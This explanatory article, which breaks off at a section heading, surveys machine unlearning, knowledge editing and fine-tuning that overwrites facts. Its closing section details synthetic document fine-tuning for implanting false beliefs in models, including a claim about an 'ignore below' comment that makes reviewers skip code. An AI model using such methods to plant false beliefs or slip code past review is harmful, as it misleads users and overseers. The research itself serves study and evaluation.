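# Can fine-tuning make a language model forget what conflicts with new rules, and what does unlearning leave behind?

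## What it means for a language model to forget

Almost all of a large language model's knowledge about the world comes from the text it was trained on. Developers sometimes want to change part of that knowledge afterwards. A fact may be out of date, a business may want the model to follow a house rule that conflicts with its usual behavior, or a court or safety team may want certain material removed. Research on knowledge editing tries to replace old facts with new ones, while research on machine unlearning tries to remove material. Both face a difficulty that Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) described to policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Unlike a database, a model has no record holding a given fact that someone could delete and then confirm is gone.

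### How training sets an answer

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding).

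The probabilities come out of a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets them. At each position in a training text, the program compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token:

loss = −log p(next token)

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set.

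Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, that LoRA cannot truly erase anything, because the original weights are all still there.

### What can happen to 350°F

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that cakes bake at 350°F, and its developers want to replace that temperature with 450°F. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted this falsehood, among others. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "Bake the cake at".

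| Outcome | 350°F | 450°F | All others | What deeper tests find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | The old fact, in plain view |
| Override with suppression | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | Brief retraining brings 350°F back |
| Override with erasure | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 350°F is as hard to teach as to a model that never had it |
| Mixed output | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Both facts, in plain view |
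| Diffuse output | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92, thinly spread | The old fact may or may not remain |

Override means only that the new answer is now more likely than the old one. The old answer may or may not still be in the weights, which is why the two override rows have identical probabilities. Under suppression, 350°F no longer appears in ordinary answers but can still be recovered another way. Suppression doesn't require a replacement answer, so a model that declines every question about cake temperatures may still have the old fact intact. Under erasure, no test recovers 350°F, even one that involves retraining.

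A mixed output gives 350°F about half the time and 450°F the other half. A diffuse output gives many different temperatures, such as 325, 375 and 400°F, with none more likely than the others. Entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, distinguishes these two kinds of apparent uncertainty. An even split between two temperatures has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even spread over 32 temperatures has an entropy of 5 bits.

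The loss explains much about which of the two to expect. Suppose a fraction q of the training passages give 450°F, the rest give 350°F, and the surrounding words don't distinguish them. If the model puts probability p on 450°F and the remainder on 350°F, its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q, where the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. Putting probability on a compromise of 400°F would raise the loss, because no passage gives that figure. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work consistent with this, in which models resolved conflicts according to how often each claim appeared, and other work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy. Real passages do differ in their surrounding words, though, so a model can also learn to give 450°F in one kind of text and 350°F in another.

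Diffuse output tends to come instead from training that lowers the probability of the old answer without supplying a new one. The usual method is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Ren and colleagues note that this does not specify what the model should output in its place, and the result is often incoherent.

### Replacing a fact, obeying a rule, losing material

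Papers on "forgetting" often run three aims together, and they need different things.

To replace a fact, the new answer has to override the old one. If the model uses the new temperature, 450°F, when it writes a recipe, programs an oven or estimates a bakery's energy bill, a leftover trace of the old one, 350°F, does little harm. It may even help, for instance when a user asks what older cookbooks recommended. But an unusual question could bring back the old answer, so the override has to hold across many contexts.

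A rule that contradicts a habit also only needs to override it, and here erasing the habit would be a mistake. A bakery whose ovens run cold might instruct the model to add 100 degrees to every temperature, but the model must still give the usual temperatures to the next customer, whose ovens work properly. Putting the rule in the prompt makes this possible because it leaves the weights unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin explain that only the context and the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) change.

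Only the aim of losing material altogether can require erasure, and whether it does depends on who holds the weights and what the developer has promised. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain them, so suppression offers weak protection once the weights are public. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses where a company keeps the weights private and controls every query. A promise to remove the influence of someone's data is stricter because it applies to the weights, whatever the model outputs.

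What counts as forgetting also depends on what "the material" is. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-level unlearning, where the model should behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents, from concept-level unlearning, where it should produce nothing about a topic. Achieving one does not ensure the other. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could retrain a model without any copyrighted images of him, and it could still draw something very like him because models generalise. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about dangerous chemistry, which a model might reconstruct by combining harmless knowledge that nobody removed.

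All of these changes can degrade other facts and skills, because many of them share the same weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which Rezaei and colleagues define, for unlearning, as unintended degradation beyond the targeted data. The standard precaution is a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. The developer minimises a combined loss, L(forget) + λL(retain), whose second term penalises changes on that material, with λ setting how heavily. Catastrophic forgetting also makes experiments harder to interpret. Some benchmarks fine-tune new facts into a model and then unlearn them, and Ren and colleagues warn that part of the apparent success may come from the ordinary fragility of recently added facts rather than from the unlearning method.

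### The reference model

"As if it had never learned this" suggests a comparison with a model that really never did. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest. A developer trains a fresh model on R alone, and this reference model becomes the target. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), state the exact version as an equality between two distributions, since training involves chance and the same data can yield many slightly different models. The models that come out of unlearning must follow the same distribution as the models that come out of training on R. An approximate version asks only that some chosen distance between the two stay under a tolerance. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use the average squared difference between the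 two models' predictions on m test inputs:

d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

where θᵤ stands for the unlearned model and θᵣ for the reference.

A model can meet this standard and still know facts that appear in F. If F is one cookbook, the reference model will still answer 350°F because many other texts give that figure, and a correctly unlearned model should do the same. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and also that a reference model may invent an answer where it lacks evidence. Someone who wants the model to say nothing about cake temperatures needs a different standard. Retraining a frontier model for each request is also far too expensive, so most comparisons use forget sets that the experimenters added by fine-tuning.

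Yu and colleagues found a less obvious problem. Developers now train models in stages, the order of the stages affects the result, and gradient ascent can amplify that effect. They proved this for linear regression with spare parameters. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, end with slightly different weights, and then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. Each step multiplies the part of their difference that lies along the directions of the forget examples by factors greater than one. For large enough t, the distance between the models after t steps is at least C(1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where C and ρ are positive constants. Because the models separate exponentially, they cannot both stay close to the same target.

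Gradient ascent ruins a model if it runs long enough, so the proof alone might not worry a practitioner who stops early. In experiments, however, models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps of unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, of roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets of general instructions, facts about made-up authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusals in the sequence, then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants. For two of the larger models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by over 20% between orders. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last, just before the unlearning. A smaller test used two wordings of the same unsafe answer and unlearned one of them. Under four training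 orders only that wording became unlikely, and under the other two both did.

The "impossibility" in the title applies only to methods that use gradients from the forget set alone and ignore the model's history. A developer who knows that history can define the target as a model trained on the same stages in the same order without the forget set. Without the history, the weights don't determine a single target. Records of the history also make other methods possible. Rezaei and colleagues take a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training, fine-tune it on the forget set, and subtract a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the final model. On several benchmarks, they report behaviour closer to the reference than existing methods achieve, sometimes even with copies saved hundreds of billions of tokens earlier.

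### Three kinds of test

The weakest test is to check the model's outputs. An experimenter asks for the baking temperature and counts how often 350°F appears. Rewording the question or asking it in another language makes the test harder to pass. Yoon and colleagues list several studies in which such small changes recovered supposedly forgotten content. Greedy decoding makes the test even weaker. If 450°F has a probability of 0.55 and 350°F has 0.40, greedy decoding always returns 450°F, so the old answer seems forgotten even though it is a close second.

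Reading the probabilities directly removes that blind spot, and examining the activations can reveal more. Slocum and colleagues use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to check whether a model represents an implanted claim the way it represents true ones. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) transplanted activations from a model whose training included facts about made-up authors into a reference model whose training did not. On its own, the reference model produced the right next token 61% of the time, presumably because much of any sentence is guessable. When the researchers replaced its activations for the current token at one layer with those of the informed model, it produced the right token every time. The complete fact was therefore already present in a single internal state before the output. They ran this test on a model before unlearning, so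 it shows what such a test can detect, but not what unlearning removes.

Retraining is the strongest test. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored unlearned knowledge. Any model can learn 350°F from text that states 350°F, so researchers have to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a reference model learn it. If the unlearned model needs twenty examples and the reference model needs two thousand, the unlearned model still contained the old fact. A stricter test is to retrain the model on some of the lost facts and check whether others come back.

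Stronger tests may themselves supply the knowledge they appear to recover. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that optimise a model's numerical input directly until the "forgotten" answer appears. They also describe a later finding that the same attacks can extract text that was never in the model's training data. Recovering a fact is therefore evidence against erasure only if the same procedure fails on a model without that fact. Failing to recover it is only provisional evidence of erasure, because an untried test might succeed.

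### The quarrel over the word

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "unlearning". In their survey, Ren and colleagues use the term broadly, covering both methods meant to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent and its variants, and methods meant to suppress it, such as refusal training, deliberately wrong answers and output filters. But they argue that the removal methods also mostly suppress knowledge. In one experiment they describe, questions about authors the model was supposed to have forgotten produced activations far from those for authors it had never encountered. If the model had lost the material, the two sets of activations should have been similar.

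Yoon and colleagues instead classify methods by what they guarantee, so they count gradient ascent as suppression from the start. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a reference model on a precisely specified forget set, and call the rest by other names, such as editing, refusal or obfuscation. Their strongest example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked mathematics solutions. Such a model could refuse every problem in that dataset, and so pass a benchmark that counts wrong answers on the forget set, while keeping all the skill it gained from the data.

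Many users care only that private or dangerous text never appears. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is a legitimate goal, but a different one. Another objection is that retraining costs too much. They reply that it remains the standard even so, and that researchers can name the best available substitute. They call the mildest proposal, keeping the broad word and adding qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", a reasonable compromise, provided that anyone who claims to have removed data compares the result to a reference model. That condition matters more than the vocabulary, because a score on forget-set questions cannot distinguish the two override rows in the cake table.

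## Fine-tuning on facts that contradict old ones

The obvious way to replace 350°F with 450°F is to fine-tune the model on text that gives the new temperature. If the model then stops answering 350°F, the contradiction may not be the reason, because fine-tuning on any new facts can make a model lose old ones, including facts the new text doesn't mention. Experiments without any contradiction show how large this effect can be.

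### New facts that contradict nothing

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pretrained a small language model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen in training, so a right answer showed that it had learned the fact and not just memorized a sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people, none of which contradicted an old one. Recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about anyone new. Adding more new people made the collapse worse.

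Part of the problem is that the model already gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. It began doing this around the time it started to recall facts about people in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs many steps to correct this overconfidence, and that the model's recall of old facts gets worse in the meantime. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen in pretraining caused no such damage. In another run, the model recalled about half of the facts about people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining, and fine-tuning on more of their biographies raised that to nearly 70% without a sudden collapse.

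The usual precaution is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new. With replay, recall of the original people still fell at first, but it recovered further than it did without replay.

To find out where the damage occurred, the researchers first looked at attention, which carries information from one word to another. The attention patterns barely changed during the collapse. The researchers then trained a tiny network without attention to link 8,192 random "names" to 30 possible values, and it forgot in much the same way when they added new names. This suggests that the damage lies in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to attributes.

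A high loss does not show that old facts have left a model's weights. Zucchet and colleagues describe much of the old knowledge as erased, but their model still got some old facts right when its loss had risen almost to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

### Old facts that come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, found a case in which the facts had plainly survived (*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, 2026). They pretrained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half and assigned one half to each group, so people in group A never came from the same cities as people in group B. Then they fine-tuned the model, with no replay, on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

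Recall of group B barely changed at first, while recall of group A dropped to 12%, rose again as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. Nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned group A, so the facts that came back must have still been in the weights. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer above every other answer in A's half for 86% of A's facts, so only answers from the other half could have ranked higher for those facts. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without the sudden drop.

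Palit and colleagues explain this with a stripped-down memory that links keys (a person plus an attribute) to values (the answers). All keys have something in common, because questions about hometowns resemble one another whoever they concern. The researchers write the key of fact i as

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is the part that every key shares, eᵢ is the part unique to the fact, and α sets how much they share. The network turns a key into a hidden state, and a final layer reads the answer off that state. A training step on a new fact moves the hidden state of every old fact too, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α. Summed over all the new facts, each old hidden state hₐ moves at the rate

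dhₐ/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. Since all the new answers lie in one half, the errors agree about the direction, and the shift favours that half for every question. The differences between one old fact and another stay largely intact.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger shared shift makes the part that identifies the individual smaller. Early in training this doesn't hurt the new facts, because the model's person-specific predictions about new people are wrong anyway. Later the individual part is needed to tell the new people apart, so training shrinks the shift again for both old and new facts. In the stripped-down memory, old facts never recovered when the researchers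 removed normalization.

The slow decline at the end has a different cause. Each new fact also pushes each old one slightly in a direction of its own, and no later step reverses those pushes. In the simple memory, removing the shared part of the weight change at the lowest point raised recall from 17% to 100%, but after about 1,000 steps it raised recall only to 91%.

This also explains why replay only partly helps. When the researchers replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in the simple memory, the lowest recall of the other 112 was 50% instead of 17%, because replay counteracted the shared shift. Their final recall was only slightly higher, at 62% instead of 54%, because replaying one fact does little to protect another from the pushes specific to that other fact.

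A real pretrained model may not behave like this toy model, so Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 422 facts, such as company headquarters and people's citizenship. In one run, they fine-tuned it on 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they used real products whose makers it could not name. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

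| | Invented people | Real products |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts recalled before fine-tuning | 87% | 87% |
| Old facts recalled after 80 steps | 28% | 73% |
| Old facts recalled after 400 steps | 38% | 55% |
| The same, with one direction of each weight change removed | 70% | 79% |
| New facts recalled after 80 steps | 3% | 46% |
| New facts recalled after 400 steps | 90% | 100% |

The model's recall of old facts about invented people collapsed before it had learned almost any of the new ones, then partly recovered. For real products, recall of the old facts declined and never recovered. The researchers' explanation is that an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the model has to learn each new fact separately and the shared shift becomes a hindrance. A product's name does hint at its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift stays useful and training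 doesn't undo it.

After 400 steps, the model trained on invented people still recalled fewer old facts than the one trained on products, so its recovery doesn't mean that training on invented people did less harm.

The fourth row of the table comes from an edit that uses no retraining. For each weight matrix in the main body of the network, the researchers computed the change since the start of fine-tuning, found the single direction that accounted for the largest share of it (typically about 15%, measured by squared size), and subtracted that direction. This restored most of the missing facts in both runs, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the ordinary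 model at the same stage of learning. Most of the steady decline with real products was therefore suppression of facts that were still in the weights.

Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new facts differ in more ways than the one they stress. The mechanism may also not explain all of the earlier collapse. A shift toward one set of answers requires the new people to have a separate set of answers, and Zucchet and colleagues did not give them one.

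### Sorting the known from the unknown

Developers often fine-tune a model to teach it a task, such as answering questions in a certain format, and teach it new facts by accident. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the two effects. They first sorted facts by how well the model already knew them, using an existing procedure called SLiCK. They asked the model each question 20 times, each time after a different random selection of three worked examples. They classed a fact as highly known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right, and discarded everything in between.

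They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out, highly known facts. Accuracy on these facts first rose to 93% as the model picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

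Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass over the known facts, freeze a copy of it as a "teacher", and continue training on all the facts with an added penalty:

loss = L(task) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same training text. With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Penalizing changes to the weights left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. A developer who doesn't need the new facts can more simply train only the attention layers. That kept held-out accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts.

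Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and answers. Under ordinary fine-tuning, held-out accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points under self-distillation and 0.9 points under attention-only training.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested which new facts do the most harm. They taught the model that invented places lay in real countries. Some places had plausible names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million facts about the plausibly named places cut held-out accuracy by 39 points, while a million facts about the coded ones cut it by at most 4. They also compared the two kinds using 10,000 facts of each, along with two further sets of names that mixed real fragments with code. The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal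 representations of the new names and those of real cities.

This fits the overlapping-keys explanation and suggests that fine-tuning on a new cake temperature is more likely to make a model lose the temperatures for bread and biscuits than the capital of France. But the experiment doesn't show whether the lost facts were still in the weights, and Kaplan and colleagues allow that some may only have been harder to recall.

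### Replacing facts outright

*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train a model on facts that truly contradict old ones. It fine-tuned BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to replace 32 facts. One example changes a glacier's location from Antarctica to Asia. The training text and the test questions used different wording.

Overwriting the facts was fairly easy. Before the change, the model answered correctly on about half of the dataset's facts. After unrestricted training of its last layer on the replacements, it gave the new answer for 82.5% of the changed facts but the correct answer for only 1.1% of the unchanged ones. Most of the other unrestricted settings preserved even fewer of the unchanged facts.

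Capping how far any single weight could move gave a much better tradeoff, with the model getting 78% of the new answers and 43% of the untouched facts right. Mixing unmodified facts into each batch added little to that. The cap became less effective as the number of replacements grew, and with 512 replacements, the best result on the untouched facts was 21%. That may be why Zhu and colleagues, whose best results came from changing only 32 facts, found limits on the weights promising, while Kaplan and colleagues, who taught thousands of facts, found them disappointing.

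These accuracy scores measure only which answer the model gave the highest probability. They would be the same whether the old answer's probability had fallen to 0.001 or was still 0.45, just behind the new answer.

### What the loss asks for

When one training set contains all the evidence for both the old and new answers, the loss is lowest if the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the passages. The gradient shows how training reaches these probabilities. Suppose a share s of otherwise similar passages says that cakes bake at 450°F and the rest say 350°F, and let p be the probability that the model gives 450.

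Before it outputs probabilities, the network computes a score for each possible token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score has a simple form: the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the passage actually contains that token and minus 0 if it does not. For the score of 450, the gradient is therefore p − 1 on a share s of the passages and p on the others. The average is

s(p − 1) + (1 − s)p = p − s

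Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the score, so it raises the score of 450 when p is below s, lowers it when p is above s, and stops when p = s. By the same argument, the probability of 350 settles at 1 − s, and the probability of any temperature that never appears in the passages falls toward zero.

With s = 0.7, the trained model says 450 in 70% of samples and 350 in 30%. The entropy of this split is

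−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

No other value of p gives a lower average loss. The minimum is about 0.61, using natural logarithms as before. A model that assigned 450 a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss would be high on the 30% of passages that give 350.

The average of the two temperatures, weighted by the evidence, is 0.7 × 450 + 0.3 × 350 = 420, but the model gives 420 no probability. This is also true if the model writes numbers digit by digit, because the first digit is 4 or 3, and in the training text a 5 follows either one.

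A blend would come from a different kind of training. Imagine a network that outputs a single number x and pays the square of its error. Its average loss is

0.7(450 − x)² + 0.3(350 − x)²

The derivative is zero at x = 420, where the loss is 2,100. Always answering 450 would give a loss of 3,000. Squared error is smaller when an answer is closer, so a compromise lowers the loss. The loss used for language models doesn't depend on how close a wrong answer is, so the model divides its probability between the two answers.

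This analysis assumes that both claims appear throughout training. Fine-tuning usually comes after pretraining, and its text contains only the new claim, so the effective share during fine-tuning is s = 1, whatever the proportions over the model's whole history. The gradient becomes p − 1, which keeps pushing the model toward 450 but weakens as p approaches 1. The final value of p depends on when training stops.

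A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on when training stops. The model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of 450 against 350, and a learning rate of 0.1. The probability of 450 starts at 0.01, passes 0.5 after about 55 steps, 0.7 after about 80 and 0.9 after about 160, and takes over 1,000 steps to reach 0.99. So if a model trained in sequence gives 450 with a probability of 0.7, that probability doesn't show how much of its evidence favoured 450. In a full-sized network, the shared shifts and individual pushes described above complicate the path further.

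Self-distillation would bring back some of the old evidence. Suppose the teacher gives 350 a probability of 0.90 and 450 a probability of 0.01, every new passage gives 450 as the answer, and the penalty has weight λ = 1. Leaving aside an adjustment that sharpens both distributions, the combined loss is lowest when the model averages the passage with the teacher, which gives 0.505 to 450 and 0.45 to 350. The new answer is then only slightly more likely than the old one. A penalty that protects what the model knows about bread and biscuits would also protect the old cake temperature, unless the developer switches it off for the new cake passages.

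### What became of 600 memorised facts

An experiment in an appendix to *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows that the results can be messy. The researchers took 400 true facts for each of five relations: a person's mother, a person's place of education, a country's capital, a work's author, and the class something belongs to. They replaced the right answer in every fact with a wrong one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany, and then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2,000 false versions.

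In the first phase of training, the model memorised bare pairs of subject and answer, joined by a made-up token with no meaning. In the second, it learned what that token stood for from ordinary questions. The researchers tested the model with ten other questions for each relation. For the author relation, these ranged from "Who wrote {subject}?" to "Who should receive credit for the authorship of {subject}?"

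Before this training, the model could answer 30.0% of the true facts, or about 600. Afterwards, those 600 divided as follows:

| Answers the model produced | Share of the memorised facts |
|---|---|
| Both the old and the new | 37.2% |
| Only the new | 29.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% |
| Only the old | 12.2% |

The new, false answer appeared for about two thirds of the memorised facts and the old one for about half. The new answer completely replaced the old one in less than a third of cases. The training text supported only the false answers, so a model that had minimised its loss on every wording would have given only those.

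The 37.2% doesn't demonstrate the 70/30 split, because the experiment didn't measure it. Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so asking the same question twice gives the same output. "Both" must mean either that one output contained both answers or that different questions produced different answers, and the researchers don't say which. If different questions produced different answers, the old answer may have survived mainly under wordings that the training didn't cover.

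"Neither" is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have spread its probability over many answers, settled on a third one, or failed to produce a name. The experiments on unrelated facts show that training on a large batch of new facts can stop a model from giving old answers even when the new facts don't contradict them, so the swapped answers may not have caused all of the 21.4%.

The model gave the false answer for 55.6% of the facts it had not known beforehand, a smaller share than for the facts it had known. Earlier knowledge evidently did not block the new answer, though the comparison is rough because the known facts may also concern more familiar subjects, which would make them easier to retrain. Surprisingly, the model also gave the true answer for 7.1% of the facts it had previously missed, even though the training stated only falsehoods about them. Palit and colleagues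 saw something similar in OLMo, whose recall of old facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 30 steps before it collapsed. In every newly correct case, OLMo had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked some other way of continuing the sentence higher still. Training on short factual statements taught it to give an answer, and the same may have happened with the 7.1%.

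### Where the two answers compete

If both answers are in the weights, some part of the network must determine which one the model gives. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for that part in four models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had one biography, and the other half had two that differed only in the person's university or employer. They trained the models on all the biographies together, so this experiment meets the condition that sequential fine-tuning violates, with s at about one half.

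Overall, the first and second biographies seem to supply the top answer about equally often. For the 1,000 people with two biographies, each model's top answer came from the second biography in 486 to 503 cases.

To trace the conflict through the network, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the hidden state at an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. They compared each model trained on conflicting biographies with a twin trained on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the provisional answer, a measure of uncertainty, fell in both versions until layer 40. It then kept falling toward 0 in the twin but rose toward 1 in the model trained on conflicting biographies. The other three models showed the same pattern near their final layers.

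Pham and colleagues don't state the unit of entropy. In bits, 1 is the entropy of the even split that the derivation predicts for s = 0.5. In natural units, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, so a value near 1 would mean that some probability had gone to other answers.

The logit lens shows where the answers diverge but not what determines which one the model gives, so the researchers tested the effect of individual attention layers. They took cases in which the model gave the second biography's answer, copied the output of one attention layer from the twin into the model at the last word of the question, and checked whether the model then gave the first biography's answer. Copying the output of the most effective layer switched the answer in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 67% in OPT-2.7B. The most effective layers were all near the end of the network.

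Each attention layer has a few dozen units called heads, and changing selected heads worked better. The researchers picked the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing answer and made their signals five times stronger. This switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The method uses nothing from the twin, so the result suggests that the losing answer was still in the model's own weights and that the new one had overridden it. A stricter test would also try to amplify a university that the model had never linked to the person, to check that the method can't produce any answer the researchers choose.

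No single set of heads seems to determine which answer the model gives across people. Some heads ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people, but replacing only those heads switched the answer in between 5% and 52% of cases. Pham and colleagues think it more likely that a separate pathway retrieves each answer and the model gives the one with the stronger signal.

Their results were weaker on a set of real-world questions with disputed or changing answers, where amplifying the selected heads worked in 48% to 78% of cases. The researchers also intervened only on attention, whereas evidence from Zucchet and colleagues suggests that the feed-forward layers store facts. The late attention heads may be carrying the two answers to the point where one is selected, rather than storing them.

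### Telling a mixed output from a diffuse one

The simplest way to check whether a model's probability is split between two answers is to add up what it gives them. In the invented cake example, the mixed output gave 0.48 to 350°F and 0.47 to 450°F, a total of 0.95. The diffuse output gave each of them 0.04, a total of 0.08. If the total is near 1 and each answer has a substantial share, the model is split between these two. A low total means that most of the probability is on other answers, and checking the next most likely ones shows whether it is concentrated on one or spread over many.

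Entropy alone can mislead. A 70/30 split between the two candidate temperatures has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and so does an output that gives 450°F a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 17 temperatures. The first model would output 350°F quite often, and the second hardly ever would. The total probability of the two candidates may also be similar in both models, so each candidate's probability matters as well as the sum.

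An answer can take several forms, such as "450", "450°F" and "four hundred and fifty", and their probabilities should be counted together. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

The sum also has to be calculated separately for each question. A model might assign nearly all its probability to 450°F when asked for a recipe and to 350°F when asked about oven settings. Averaging the probabilities over the two questions would suggest an even split, even though the model strongly favored one answer to each.

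## Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

When Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 false statements, many of the true answers survived, perhaps because the training covered too few ways of asking. Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to avoid this by using more text and more varied text. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and the developer fine-tunes another model on them. Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 24 claims, including the one about cakes and 450°F. They compared it with putting the claim in the prompt and editing the weights directly, which both take less compute.

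The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how far a model treats an implanted claim like the rest of its knowledge, rather than only repeating it when asked. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurements, whether or not a language model can believe anything in the human sense.

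### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description gives background, supporting reasons and consequences that the claim alone leaves open. Without these details, the documents could contradict one another, for example about whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

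Next, a language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, then criticizes and revises the drafts. Documents revised once implanted the claims more effectively, but a second round of revision didn't help. The finished set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per claim to generate.

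Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on the mixture. They used the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

They also varied the documents to find out what makes them effective. Stating the claim directly and sticking to the world description helped a lot, while realism mattered much less. It made no clear difference whether the documents credited the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none.

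The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of the world description with documents from many different writing prompts. The resulting models did about equally well on direct questions, but those trained on varied documents used the claim much more often in indirect tasks. A test made up only of direct questions would have missed the main benefit of variety.

Models began to accept most claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. One implausible claim was that programmers routinely write an "ignore below" comment that makes reviewers skip code. Training on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones, for the same number of steps, reduced the share of answers that agreed with this claim from 80% to 50%.

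### Why the web pages and the tag are there

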